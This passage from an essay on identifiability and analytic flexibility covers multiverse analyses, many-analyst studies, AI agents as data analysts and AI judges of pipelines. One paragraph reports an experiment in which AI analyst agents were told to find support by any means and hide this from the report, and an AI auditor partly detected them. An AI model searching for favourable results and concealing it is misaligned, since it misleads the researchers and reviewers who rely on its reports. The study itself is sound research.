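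It can matter in other settings. Suppose people always rank outcome A above B and B above C. On a scale where A is worth 1 and C is worth 0, B could still be worth 0.9 or 0.1. An agent choosing between B for certain and an even chance of A or C should take B in the first case and gamble in the second. Rankings without errors can't distinguish the two cases, but inconsistent rankings might. If people make more mistakes when two outcomes are close in value, in the way the standard model assumes, they would choose A over B about 52% of the time in the first case and 71% in the second. Estimating B's value this way is only as reliable as that assumption about mistakes.

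*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives another case, in which a task can end early. If people compare clips of equal length, adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't affect their choices. But in a maze where each step has a reward of −1, adding 2 changes the best policy from leaving quickly to never leaving, because each step then has a reward of +1.

A new environment can also expose differences that did not matter before. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 1 have the same average as 3 and −1, so an expert would behave the same way under both. If the first outcome becomes 90% likely, the averages become 1 and 2.6. Skalse and colleagues prove that when researchers infer rewards from an expert's behaviour alone and an action's outcome probabilities then change, the action's expected reward can take any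 value.

They also show that combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity if each rules out rewards that the other allows, and they suggest collecting data from several environments. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) takes a similar approach to reward models that estimate both an answer's average value and how much people disagree about it. If the values are Gaussian and independent, doubling every average and every standard deviation leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine the scale. The paper adds two coarse "anchor" labels to the comparisons and proves that they make the model identifiable. In its experiments, the method still worked with only half the anchor data.

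## Which pipelines should be allowed to count?

The EEG audit of depression included windows too short to capture many brain rhythms, and Mahale's study of GPT-2 included circuits that did little better than guessing. Disagreement from pipelines like these is weak evidence against a finding. Only admissible pipelines should count, so someone has to decide which reasons for defending a pipeline are good enough.

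### Three criteria

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, recommend reporting the results of all reasonable specifications. A specification is one complete set of analysis choices, and it is reasonable if it meets three criteria:

- It is consistent with the theory under test.
- The researcher expects it to be statistically valid for the data.
- It is not redundant with another specification in the set.

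For a pipeline, the first criterion means that it has to measure the target. In a study of the brain's own signals, the uncleaned pipeline from Kessler and colleagues' visual search experiment would fail, because its score depends partly on eye movements. A pipeline that puts one person's recordings in both the training and the test data fails the second criterion. Simonsohn and colleagues illustrate the third with the transformations log(x + 1) and log(x + 1.1), which are practically the same.

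They accept that competent researchers will disagree about which specifications are valid. Reporting the results of every specification a researcher considers valid at least shows whether two researchers reached different conclusions because they consider different analyses valid or because each reported a few favourable results from much the same set.

### Equivalent, unequal and uncertain choices

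Multiverse analyses run every combination of a set of analysis choices, but many published ones give little justification for treating the options as equally good. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, divide choices into three types. They illustrate these types by estimating the direct effect of inflammation on depression in simulated data on 300 people, with four blood markers as imperfect measures of inflammation.

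Options are **Type E (equivalent)** when they should give the same answer apart from chance. One example is the cut-off for excluding extreme blood values. Three common rules left between 283 and 289 people in the sample, and there was no reason to prefer any of them.

In a **Type N (non-equivalent)** decision, some options are better than others, or they estimate different effects. If four markers each correlate at 0.60 with inflammation, their sum can correlate at 0.83, so using a single marker is worse. Del Giudice and Gangestad criticise a 2019 study of teenagers' well-being by Orben and Przybylski on these grounds, because it included more than 15,000 measures made from parts of questionnaires. For one 25-item questionnaire, signal makes up about 80% of the variance in the full score but only about 14% of the variance in a single item.

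In a **Type U (uncertain)** choice, the options may well differ, but nobody knows which is better. In the simulated study, the uncertain choice is whether to adjust for fatigue. If inflammation causes fatigue and fatigue contributes to depression, an analyst who wants the direct effect of inflammation should adjust for fatigue. But if inflammation and depression both cause fatigue, adjusting creates a false association, because among equally tired people, those without inflammation are more likely to have another cause of fatigue, such as depression. The choice between ordinary and imaginary coherence in EEG is also Type U.

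Only Type E options belong together in one multiverse. Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend dropping the worse Type N options, or analysing them separately if they answer another question of interest. For a Type U choice, they recommend exploring each option separately.

### Padding and pruning

To show what happens without this sorting, they combined 19 ways of using the markers, 16 sets of covariates and four ways of handling outliers. They then built two small multiverses, one for each account of fatigue. The true effect was 0.20, but imperfect markers made the observable effect somewhat smaller.

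| Analyses included | Number | Range of estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 1,216 | −0.16 to 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Fatigue is a result of both (true in the simulation) | 6 | 0.14 to 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Fatigue contributes to depression | 6 | −0.04 to 0.01 | −0.02 |

The padded multiverse suggests that the effect is unstable and probably close to zero. The small multiverses show that almost all of the important disagreement comes from one question about fatigue. These data can't settle that question because the two accounts of fatigue predict the same relationships among the variables, just as the original and reversed chains of $X_1$, $Y$ and $X_2$ do.

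Del Giudice and Gangestad deliberately built the large multiverse without judging which analyses belonged in it, and they knew the true effect. In a real study, an analyst who was sure that fatigue contributes to depression would have kept only the last six analyses. Those six agree closely but are all wrong, so agreement within a carefully chosen set does not show that the choice was right.

Redundant options cause a different problem, because counting specifications gives more weight to whichever option has the most variants. Suppose there are two defensible measures and only one supports the hypothesis, so the support rate is 50%. If the analyst adds eight near-copies of the supportive measure, the rate rises to 90%, although the range of results barely changes.

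Pruning a multiverse after seeing the results can hide disagreement. Simonsohn and colleagues reanalysed a study that had reported more deaths from hurricanes with feminine names. Their 1,728 reasonable specifications gave estimates from one fewer death to 12 more. Most estimates had the predicted sign, but only 37 were statistically significant in that direction. A researcher who kept just those 37 could report a multiverse in which every analysis supported the published claim.

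The original researchers and their critics disagreed about which hurricanes and covariates to include. Simonsohn and colleagues found that even when they kept the original choices on these points, changing almost any other arbitrary choice made the effect non-significant, so they didn't need to resolve the dispute.

Researchers can still use the data to judge which pipelines are admissible, as long as they don't consider the result of interest. In the inflammation example, the fourth marker barely correlated with the other three, which is a reason to suspect it. Dropping it because it weakened the association with depression would be pruning based on the result.

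### Many analysts, one question

Another way to find admissible pipelines is to ask many experts to analyse the same data, as in the fMRI study with 70 teams. *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn et al., 2018) asked 29 teams whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams reported odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, where 1 means no difference. Twenty of the 29 teams found a significant positive effect. The teams used 21 different combinations of covariates.

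*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) describes a study by Breznau and colleagues (2022) in which 73 teams tested a hypothesis about immigration and social policy and disagreed even about the sign of the effect. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that the factors Breznau and colleagues identified explained only 2.6% of the variance in the results, and 95.2% remained unexplained.

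Menkveld and colleagues (2024) had 164 finance teams test six hypotheses about market quality on the same sample. They found that the variation between teams, which they call a "nonstandard error", was about as large as the ordinary standard errors.

Organisers may choose questions on which they expect analysts to disagree. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, therefore drew a stratified random sample of 100 published studies and had at least five analysts re-examine one claim from each. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. Effect sizes agreed less often, with only 34% within 0.05 standard deviations of the original and 57% within 0.20. The analysts had seen the original studies, which may have made their choices more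 alike.

### Were the teams answering the same question?

As Auspurg and Brüderl (2024) explain in *Toward a more credible assessment of the credibility of science*, these projects assume that the more analysts' results vary, the less certain the answer is. That inference fails if the analysts were answering different questions. When the two sociologists reanalysed the soccer data, they found at least four interpretations of the question in the teams' reports. Some teams compared the raw rates of red cards. Most asked about discrimination, which means comparing players who are alike in other relevant ways. Others looked for the variables that best predicted red cards, and a few tried unusual methods to add variety.

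Choosing covariates by how well they predict the outcome can bias an estimate of discrimination. For example, a player's goals may help predict his red cards, because a player who is sent off and suspended has less time to score. Goals are then partly a consequence of red cards, like $X_2$ in the running example, so an analyst who wants to measure discrimination should not adjust for them.

Auspurg and Brüderl then interpreted the question as one about discrimination and ran hundreds of specifications. Their results varied much less than the teams' had. This shows that a clear question can have a fairly stable answer. It doesn't show how much of the teams' disagreement came from answering different questions, because many reports were too vague to classify. The two researchers also chose all the specifications themselves, and other experts might have included more varied ones.

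Later studies used AI agents as analysts, which makes it easy to repeat an analysis many times while holding the target quantity fixed. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 analyses with four language models from 2025. The agents used the soccer data, a randomised trial of whether AI help slows programmers down, and a US election survey on television news and political views. The researchers specified the quantity to estimate for each dataset, such as an adjusted difference in the risk of a red card. The agents still disagreed, and in the election data even valid analyses gave estimates on both sides of zero.

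So different questions can't be the whole explanation for the varying estimates, although this test did not fully remove them. The agents chose which covariates to adjust for, and Simonsohn and colleagues themselves later warned that analyses with different covariates usually answer different questions. The programming trial is a better test, because random assignment makes background covariates unrelated to the treatment on average. The agents' estimates varied there too. But when Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human soccer team and allowed them to depart from it, the estimates clustered around that team's result.

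Gao and Xiao's experiment supports the objection more strongly. They had 150 agents, all running Anthropic's Claude models, test six hypotheses modelled on those of Menkveld and colleagues. The agents estimated yearly trends in the trading of a large US stock fund from 2015 to 2024. The table gives the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the estimates, for four of the hypotheses.

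| Trend | Most influential choice | All agents (points per year) | Agents who made the same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | Dollars or shares | 10.69 | 0.11–0.25 |
| Gap between buying and selling prices | Logarithm or raw level | 0.43 | 0.003–0.11 |
| Volatility | Logarithm or raw level | 0.54 | 0.005–0.12 |
| Market efficiency | Type of measure, signed or absolute | 2.43 | 1.45–2.73 |

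For trading volume, the choice between measuring in dollars and measuring in shares explained 95% of the variance. Volume rose by about 6.1% a year in dollars and fell by about 4.6% a year in shares. Both can be true, because the average price rose. The agents were therefore measuring two different quantities, each with a precise answer.

Market efficiency is less clear. Many agents measured it by autocorrelation, which is zero if past price changes don't help to predict the next one. The median trend was +1.6% a year for agents who used absolute values and −0.6% for those who kept the sign. Gao and Xiao treat this as a purely computational choice, but here too the agents may have been answering different questions. If autocorrelation moves from −0.10 to −0.05, its signed value rises while the market becomes more efficient. The absolute value seems a better measure of distance from perfect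 efficiency, and that would make this a Type N choice. Estimates still varied a good deal among agents who made the same choice.

### Steering and imitation

Bertran and colleagues also varied the agents' instructions. They told some agents that the hypothesis was probably false, some that it was probably true, and some neither. They told two further groups to search for analyses that supported it, and told one of these groups to succeed by any means and not to mention this in the report. In the election data, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher with these most extreme instructions than when agents were told it was probably false. In the programming trial, it was 66 points higher.

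This gap shows how far someone can push the result on purpose, not how much honest analysts disagree. The difference between sceptical and enthusiastic instructions was modest. A deliberately selected analysis can look reasonable on its own, but it is inadmissible because of how the analyst chose it, which a reader of the final report usually can't see.

Gao and Xiao tested whether AI agents would converge if they could learn from one another. After receiving written reviews from other agents, 42% changed at least one measure, but the spread of results hardly changed. The agents then read the five highest-rated reports. Within the types of measure on which they converged, the spread fell by 80–99%, but largely because they copied, so their agreement is not evidence that the shared choice is better. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of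 those that had used shares switched to dollars.

An option's popularity among AI analysts is also weak evidence. When measuring efficiency, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet chose autocorrelation, while every agent running Claude Opus chose a different measure. Of 35 agents running OpenAI's models, 34 measured volume in shares, so the spread was 1.7 points instead of 10.7. None of the 150 Claude agents calculated yearly change the way 58% of the human teams did, though the wording of the instructions may have discouraged it. A set of pipelines from one family of models can therefore leave out much of the disagreement among experts.

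### Ten published papers

Gao and Xiao then replaced the crowd of analysts with agents that had separate tasks. For each of ten papers from a management journal, one agent listed the options and another judged them by Simonsohn and colleagues' criteria before anyone had estimated anything. The judge also fixed the method for testing significance. Of 1,857 options, it rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. Other agents ran 1,755 specifications, built mainly from the valid options, and checked the code.

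The agents reproduced the original estimates of all ten papers. A conclusion "survived" in a specification if the effect had the published sign and was significant at the 5% level. The share of specifications in which a conclusion survived ranged from 0% in two papers to 78% for the main outcome of another. Effects usually kept their published sign in more specifications than they remained significant.

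In Paper C, 95% of specifications had the published sign but only 3% survived. The treatment applied to whole geographic areas, so observations within an area were not independent evidence about the treatment. The original analysis had not fully accounted for this. When the agents did so, the p-value of the paper's own specification rose from below 0.001 to 0.15. The typical effect was slightly larger than the published one, so the result is better described as uncertain than as refuted.

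Paper A's effect was positive in all 216 specifications, though it was typically about half the published size after the agents removed control variables that the treatment might have affected.

Paper J shows that screening the options is not enough. Its conclusion held in 91 of 192 specifications, but 90 of those 91 also showed an "effect" before the treatment had happened. Requiring every specification to show no effect before treatment would have left only one supportive analysis.

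The ten papers were not a random sample, so the survival rates don't show how reliable the journal is. Low survival can also mean that a study was too small to detect its effect under a stricter test.

### Is an AI judge a sound gatekeeper?

An AI judge can apply written criteria to hundreds of options and give a reason for each decision. In Gao and Xiao's system, the judge does this before any results exist, so it cannot reject options because of their results at that stage. The agents that checked the code also found serious mistakes, including an invalid procedure that another agent had labelled a randomisation test.

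Bertran and colleagues' auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged completed analyses instead. It could read everything the agent had done, and it passed 67% of the runs. It detected much of the deliberate searching, rejecting 57% of runs in which the agent had been told to find support by any means, compared with 21–23% of runs with sceptical, neutral or enthusiastic instructions. Screening reduced the differences in results between instructions but did not eliminate them. The auditor also missed some cases in which an agent had confused the direction of the effect, and the researchers corrected these with a simple program.

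The auditor rejected 18% of the runs by agents that used the same model as it did, compared with 26–48% for the other three models. Those agents may have done better work, or the auditor may have been biased towards work like its own, and the comparison can't show which. Rejecting whole runs can also remove good options along with bad ones, for example when an agent makes a sensible choice but doesn't report the uncertainty. Balaji and colleagues recommend judging each choice across all the runs instead.

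To see how much depends on the judge, Gao and Xiao repeated the whole assessment of the ten papers with an OpenAI model. The two models agreed on 221 of the 334 options they could match, or 66%. Agreement was higher on statistical methods (74%) than on what to measure and in whom (60%), which is where the target is at stake. The overall verdicts agreed for six papers. These are the other four:

| Paper | Survival, Claude models | Survival, OpenAI model | Source of the difference |
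|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0% | Significance test |
| D, main outcome | 78% | 0% | Significance test |
| H | 0% | 38% | Significance test |
| I | 10% | 46% | OpenAI model did not propose a control for existing trends |

A third, newer model, GPT-6 Astra, judged four of the papers but did not settle the disagreement. It agreed with the other two models on Paper B, where the main issue has a standard textbook answer. On A, D and H its judgments were the most cautious of the three, and it approved none of the proposed significance tests for A and D.

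Agreement between models would not prove them right either, because they may miss the same problems. Neither study measured how often a judge accepts a bad pipeline or rejects a good one. That would require cases with known answers, and Gao and Xiao call for a benchmark that includes them. Human reviewers are not clearly a good standard, because in Aczel and colleagues' project, analyses that peers rated high quality were no more likely to confirm the original conclusion than those rated medium quality.

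For now, an AI judge is most useful for catching clear errors and recording the reason for each exclusion. When competent judges disagree about an option, the choice is Type U, and the researcher should report the results both with and without that option instead of dropping one set on a single judge's verdict.

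## What evidence can separate pipelines that tie?

A researcher who reports results under both options of a Type U choice may still want to know which option is right. More data will help only if the rival accounts predict different data. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, treat this as a principle of experimental design, and Bayes' theorem explains it. After an observation, the odds of one account against another are multiplied by the ratio of the observation's probability under the first account to its probability under the second. If both accounts give the observation the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

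Golan and colleagues applied the principle to models of how people recognise handwritten digits. Ordinary digits are a poor test because very different models label nearly all of them correctly, so they started from random noise and adjusted the image until two models classified it as different digits, such as a 7 and a 3. Thirty people then judged 720 of these images and 100 ordinary ones. A person's answer can't match both models, so it counts against at least one of them. The model that best predicted people's judgements estimates how likely each digit is to produce the image. Even this model did not fully explain the judgements, so predicting them better than the other models did not make it a correct account of human vision.

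*Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (Golan, Guo and colleagues, 2022) compared six networks as models of how people judge the similarity of faces. With random faces, no network was significantly better than all the others. The same was true with faces that covered an even range of similarity, even though people judged these very consistently, so noisy judgments were not the reason. With faces chosen to make the networks disagree, one network clearly beat the other five, and it did so again with a second set. That network had been trained to recover the three-dimensional face behind an image by reversing the rendering process of the same generator that produced the test faces, which gave it an advantage.

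However, cases where two pipelines disagree are not always informative. In the running example, the $X_1$ and $X_2$ pipelines put one patient in three on opposite sides of the zero cut-off. Checking those patients' symptoms would show that each pipeline is right half the time, whether $X_1$ or $X_2$ causes the symptom. For such cases to separate the pipelines, the rival accounts of the target must also predict different observations.

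### Interventions

Three causal graphs fit the passive recordings of $X_1$, $Y$ and $X_2$ equally well. They predict different results when someone changes a variable from outside:

| Experiment | Original chain, $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$ | Reversed chain, $X_2 \to Y \to X_1$ | $Y$ influences both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to $X_1$, measure $Y$ | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Add 1 to $X_2$, measure $Y$ | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
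| Add 1 to $Y$, measure $X_1$ | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Add 1 to $Y$, measure $X_2$ | +1 | 0 | +1 |

A trial that raises $X_1$ by one unit in a random half of 64 people has about an 80% chance of detecting the effect in the original chain. If raising $X_1$ has no effect on $Y$, two graphs remain. A drug that acts directly on the symptom would distinguish all three graphs in one experiment, if the researchers measure both $X_1$ and $X_2$ afterwards.

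These predictions assume that the treatment changes only the intended variable. If brain stimulation raises $X_1$ but also worsens the symptom by some other route, $Y$ could rise even in the reversed chain. Sham stimulation controls for the experience of being treated, but not for current that reaches neighbouring regions. A null result may also mean the trial was too small. A clear positive result applies to changes of that size in patients like those in the trial, and doesn't show how $X_1$ acts.

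Changing an input to fitted models can show where a real experiment would be informative, but not which model is right. In a simulation, McCormick trained 22 models on data in which two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, were almost equal. All the models predicted new data about equally well, with mean squared errors of roughly 0.003 to 0.005, but their predictions diverged markedly when he varied $x_2$ alone.

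### New environments

Researchers who can't intervene can look for places where something else has changed a variable. Suppose the original chain is true, and the variance of $X_1$ is 1 in the first clinic and 4 in a second. The slope of $Y$ on $X_1$ is 1 in both clinics, but the slope of $Y$ on $X_2$ rises from 0.50 to 0.71 because more of the variation in $X_2$ now comes from the symptom. The variance of $Y$ also rises from 2 to 5. If the symptom arises in the same way in both clinics, its dependence on its causes should not change. The change in the slope on $X_2$ therefore rules out the reversed chain, in which $X_2$ influences $Y$, and the change in the variance of $Y$ rules out the graph in which neither variable influences $Y$. Invariant causal prediction, one of McCormick's examples of a method with explicit assumptions, uses this reasoning.

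The conclusion assumes that the symptom arises in the same way in both clinics. Without that assumption, a reversed chain with different slopes and noise in each clinic would fit all the data. The clinics also have to differ in a relevant way, since a second clinic with the same distribution of patients only increases the sample size.

### A second instrument

Another measurement can help when a hidden variable is the problem. Suppose stress, $U$, affects both a brain measure $X$ and a symptom $Y$, while $X$ has no effect on $Y$:

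$$U \sim N(0,1), \qquad X = U + N(0,1), \qquad Y = U + N(0,1).$$

The slope of $Y$ on $X$ is 0.5. If researchers adjust for a stress questionnaire $W = U + N(0,1)$, the slope falls only to 0.33, because the questionnaire is an imperfect measure of stress. Now suppose they have another questionnaire, $Z = U + N(0,1)$, whose errors are independent of the others. They can use it to correct for the error in $W$. If $\beta$ is the effect of $X$ and $\gamma$ the coefficient of $W$, the covariances give two equations:

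$$\operatorname{Cov}(Y,X) = \beta\operatorname{Var}(X) + \gamma\operatorname{Cov}(W,X), \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(Y,Z) = \beta\operatorname{Cov}(X,Z) + \gamma\operatorname{Cov}(W,Z).$$

With the numbers above, these equations become $1 = 2\beta + \gamma$ and $1 = \beta + \gamma$, so $\beta = 0$, the correct value. McCormick cites a more general result by Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen, who showed that two suitable proxies can identify a causal effect even though nobody observes the hidden variable.

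This works only if the instruments' errors are uncorrelated. If the errors of $W$ and $Z$ have a covariance of 0.5, perhaps because the same people exaggerate on both questionnaires, the estimate is 0.25 instead of zero. Two EEG measures have the same problem if signals spreading across the scalp distort both.

Sometimes the missing evidence is a measurement of a known system. In an example from *Joining Forces of Bayesian and Frequentist Methodology* (2012), the initial experiment identified only three of a model's parameters. Four were structurally non-identifiable (no amount of the same data would determine them), and two more were practically non-identifiable (the available data were too weak). All the parameters became identifiable with data from an extended experiment.

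### Negative controls and unwanted predictions

A negative control tests for an effect where there should be none. Economists, for example, check whether a policy seems to have had an effect before it became law. In an EEG study that shows pictures in random order, a classifier should not be able to identify a picture from recordings made before it appears. If it can, information has leaked into the data. Passing a negative control rules out only the faults that would show up in it, so the EEG check would not detect eye movements that begin when the picture appears.

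In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Amanda Coston applies the same reasoning to predictors that may track a quantity they should not. For example, a depression classifier may mostly detect anxiety or chronic pain, which often accompany depression. Her test first fits a logistic curve to predict each outcome from the model's score. For each person, it then ranks the acceptable outcomes and the unwanted one by their losses. The model passes if the unwanted outcome tends to rank significantly worse than it would by chance.

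Coston tested a model that predicts first-year law-school grades from earlier grades and an admission test. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed the test for gender, which was the worst-predicted outcome for 46% of applicants and the best-predicted for only 2%. It failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91%. A version trained to conceal race also failed, although it would have passed without the refitting step.

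Refitting does not correct for how common each outcome is. In these data, 93% of applicants are white. After refitting, a score with no information would give everyone a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of above-median grades. Its average log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened) would be 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades, so a useless model would appear to predict race better than grades. The AUC does not depend on how common each outcome is, and the original model's AUC was 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades, so the concern about that model remains. The other model may have failed only because of the imbalance.

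One way to test a score is to check whether it predicts its intended outcome better than it predicts other traits. Coston stresses that failing this test is inconclusive. The COMPAS score did not predict re-arrest significantly better than it predicted being under 25, and the comparison with race narrowly missed the significance threshold ($p = 0.0255$ against a limit of 0.025). Passing would not have shown that re-arrest is a good measure of crime. A researcher could compare two tied depression pipelines by checking how well each predicts anxiety among people with the same diagnosis.

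### Test objects with a known answer

Hospitals check scanners with phantoms, which are objects with known contents. Two pipelines that give different values for the same property of a phantom can't both be right. Simulated data serve the same purpose and are cheaper. But a pipeline that is accurate on a phantom may still fail on a brain, which moves and contains things the phantom lacks.

Researchers who study neural networks face a similar trade-off. They can force a small network to carry out a chosen algorithm and check whether an interpretability method finds it, but the result may not apply to networks that learn their own algorithms in ordinary training. Researchers also need a sound way to compare a pipeline's answer with the known one. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) found that existing metrics for whether a model has recovered the true factors behind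 its data can fail, even in settings that the classical theory covers.

### Mendel's peas

McCormick's main simulation uses an experiment that biologists already know how to explain. Mendel crossed peas that had round yellow seeds with peas that had wrinkled green ones, and all the offspring were round and yellow. When he crossed these hybrids with one another, he got round-yellow, round-green, wrinkled-yellow and wrinkled-green seeds in a ratio of about 9:3:3:1. Mendel proposed that a plant has two hereditary factors for each trait and passes on one of them at random, with round and yellow dominant. McCormick's rival rule has no hereditary factors. Each seed is round with probability 3/4 and, independently, yellow with probability 3/4, regardless of its parents. Both rules predict a ratio of exactly 9:3:3:1 for the hybrid cross.

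A testcross pairs a hybrid with a wrinkled-green plant. Mendel's rule predicts equal numbers of all four types, while the rival rule predicts 9:3:3:1. If Mendel is right, each testcross offspring typically multiplies the odds in his favour by 4/3, so 16 offspring multiply them by about 100. Offspring from the hybrids alone would leave the odds unchanged, however many there were.

McCormick also trained small neural networks to predict the offspring's appearance from the parents'. He trained 60 networks only on crosses between hybrids, and another 60 on four kinds of cross, including the testcross, each labelled by kind. He then used all the networks to predict the outcome of a testcross and measured the spread, the average total difference between a network's four probabilities and the group's mean. Among networks whose log loss was within 0.01 of the best in their group, training on the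 four labelled kinds of cross reduced the spread from 0.095 to 0.029.

The second group had trained on the cross that McCormick asked about, so its closer agreement is unsurprising. A harder test would be to withhold the testcross and see whether the other labelled crosses are enough to predict it. The first group's result is more instructive. On average, its near-optimal networks gave round-yellow seeds a probability of almost a half, when the correct figure is a quarter, so their error was several times larger than their spread. Someone who judged the answer by how closely these networks agreed would have been far too confident.

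### Choosing the right questions

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Accuracy*, show how to check in advance whether a test can distinguish rival accounts. They ask whether a language model that solves a logic puzzle also responds correctly when the puzzle changes. Each puzzle has three versions: the original, one with an edit that changes the correct answer, and one with an irrelevant fact added. The answer is "true", "false" or "unknown", and there are six ways to assign these to the letters A, B and C. The researchers can read the model's answer from the text it writes or from the probabilities it gives to the three options. Together, these variations make $3 \times 6 \times 2 = 36$ test cells.

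They listed seven policies that a model might follow. One always responds correctly. Others ignore every edit, react to any edit, always choose the same letter, or fail only under some letter codes or one way of reading the answer. The target here is whether a policy always responds correctly. Two policies collide if they differ in the target but give the same responses in every observed cell. The test identifies the target if and only if no two policies collide. This applies the general definition of identifiability to a finite list, so a computer can check it without running a language model.

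| Cells observed | Number of cells | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Original puzzle | 1 | 6 |
| Also the edit that changes the answer | 2 | 3 |
| Also the irrelevant edit | 3 | 2 |
| Also both ways of reading the answer | 6 | 1 |
| Also all six letter codes | 36 | 0 |

With only the original puzzles, all seven policies look the same. The full set of 36 cells distinguishes them all, but far fewer are needed to tell the correct policy from the six faulty ones. For each faulty policy, Luo and colleagues listed the cells where its response differs from the correct one, then looked for the smallest set containing at least one cell from every list (a minimum hitting set). Two cells are enough, and 26 pairs work. Each pair combines a written answer to a puzzle whose correct answer has changed with a probability-based answer to a puzzle with an irrelevant edit. A model that ignores edits fails on the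 first, and a model that reacts to any edit fails on the second. With suitable letter codes, the same two cells also distinguish the other four faulty policies from the correct one.

The number two depends on which policies are listed. A model that failed only under a letter code outside the chosen pair would pass. The procedure is most useful for finding collisions, because a single collision proves that a test can't answer the question. Finding none is more reassuring the more complete the list is.

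Luo and colleagues also tested two small language models from 2024. On a balanced set of puzzles, the models solved 62.0% of the original versions but got all three versions right for only 32.4% of the puzzles. On puzzles from another source, the figures were 64.6% and 33.1%. The second figure can't exceed the first, because it also requires a correct answer to the original. A model with an independent 62% chance of solving each version would get all three right only 24% of the time, so the gap alone doesn't show that the edited versions are especially hard.

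In a smaller pilot, models that had solved the original puzzle switched to the new correct answer after only 17% of the edits that changed the answer, but correctly kept their answer after 92% of the irrelevant edits. This suggests that they often ignored edits. However, the correct answer after the first kind of edit was always "unknown", so a reluctance to choose "unknown" could also have contributed. The edits also differed in form, as one kind replaced a supporting fact and the other added a new fact.

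### Enough independent conditions

The same problem arises when researchers compare methods by benchmark scores. *Benchmark Method-Comparisons Are Posterior Identifiability Problems* (2026) treats the gap between two methods as a sum of several unknown effects: the algorithm's own, its interaction with the type of task, and its interaction with the hardware. Isolating the algorithm's effect requires at least as many independent conditions as there are unknowns.

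Suppose the observed gap is $a + ch$, where $a$ is the algorithm's own advantage, $h$ is the share of the work that runs on a certain chip, and $c$ is the extra advantage on that chip. If the gap is 4 points at $h = 1$, then $a + c = 4$, and repeating the test can't separate $a$ from $c$. A second test with a gap of 1 point at $h = 0$ would show that $a = 1$ and $c = 3$. A second test at $h = 0.9$ would also give estimates of both, but the estimate of $a$ would be ten times the gap at $h = 0.9$ minus nine times the gap at $h = 1$, and its standard error would be about 13 times that of a single gap.

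The paper's simulations show both effects. The standard deviation of the algorithm's estimated effect was 0.75 with one workload, close to its value before any data, and 0.012 with five. It dropped sharply at three workloads, which equals the number of unknowns. When the conditions were nearly redundant, the data reduced the initial uncertainty by only 27%, compared with 95% for well-chosen conditions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) makes a similar distinction for leaderboards of AI agents. When few agents share the same surrounding software, the results may still show that the software matters, but not how much.

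### Choosing the slightly better score

Researchers often lack such evidence and choose by a rule, most commonly taking the pipeline with the best score, even if its lead is small. This rule is reasonable when the target varies smoothly with the predictor and the score is close to the best attainable. In the example with two correlated features, raising $R^2$ from 0.494 to nearly 0.499 narrowed the range of each coefficient considerably. The rule is not reasonable when the same predictor is compatible with several targets, as in the original and reversed chains.

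Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested the rule on data for which they knew the correct answer. Neuroscientists often compare artificial vision networks by how well they predict human judgements, after fitting a linear transformation of each network's features. Avitan and Golan fitted 20 networks to 4.5 million judgements about which of three pictures was the odd one out. Several networks came close to the highest accuracy that the variation between people allows, and none was significantly better than all the others. They then generated artificial judgements from each fitted network, refitted all 20 to those judgements, and checked whether the network that had produced them scored best.

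With a few thousand judgements, the network that had produced them ranked first less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% by guessing. With 100,000 judgements it ranked first less than half the time, and with 4.2 million still less than 80%. The errors were systematic, with one network often ranking first on judgements that others had produced. Networks whose features had needed large changes to match human judgements were harder to identify. Each simulation had to relearn those changes from limited data, so a network whose features needed less change could do better.

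Less flexible fitting made the right network easier to identify but lowered predictive accuracy. A researcher who chose the fitting method by accuracy would therefore get the one that distinguishes the networks least. The percentages depend on the 20 candidates and on this task. Real comparisons are harder in one respect, because the human visual system is not among the candidates.

The rule is even less reliable when scores are near 100%, because few results then distinguish the models. *Saturation in Single-Cell Foundation Model Benchmarks Signals Identifiability Failure, Not Solved Capability* (2026) simulated nine models of cell biology on a benchmark with 200 entries. As the average pass rate rose from 50% to 95%, the probability that the top-scoring model was the best fell from 0.75 to 0.41. This is a problem even if the only goal is to find the model that predicts best.

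### Choosing the simplest account

Simplicity works well as a criterion when researchers have good reason to expect a simple law. McCormick points to methods that search for the equations of physical systems. If the law has only a few terms from a known list, and the measurements cover conditions where those terms have different effects, choosing the shortest adequate equation can recover the right one. This depends on what researchers know about physics as well as on the preference for short equations.

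McCormick's pea example shows how choosing the simplest explanation can fail. The rival to Mendel's explanation is arguably simpler, because it needs only two probabilities and no hidden factors. It fits the hybrids' offspring perfectly, but the testcross shows that it is wrong. Simplicity also depends on how researchers describe the data. With the two correlated brain regions, the model with the fewest variables uses only one region. If researchers had recorded the regions' sum and difference instead, the simplest model would use the sum, which correctly gives both regions equal weight. McCormick recommends that anyone who relies on simplicity state the criterion, list the alternatives it excluded, and say what evidence would overturn the choice.

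### Choosing the most stable conclusion

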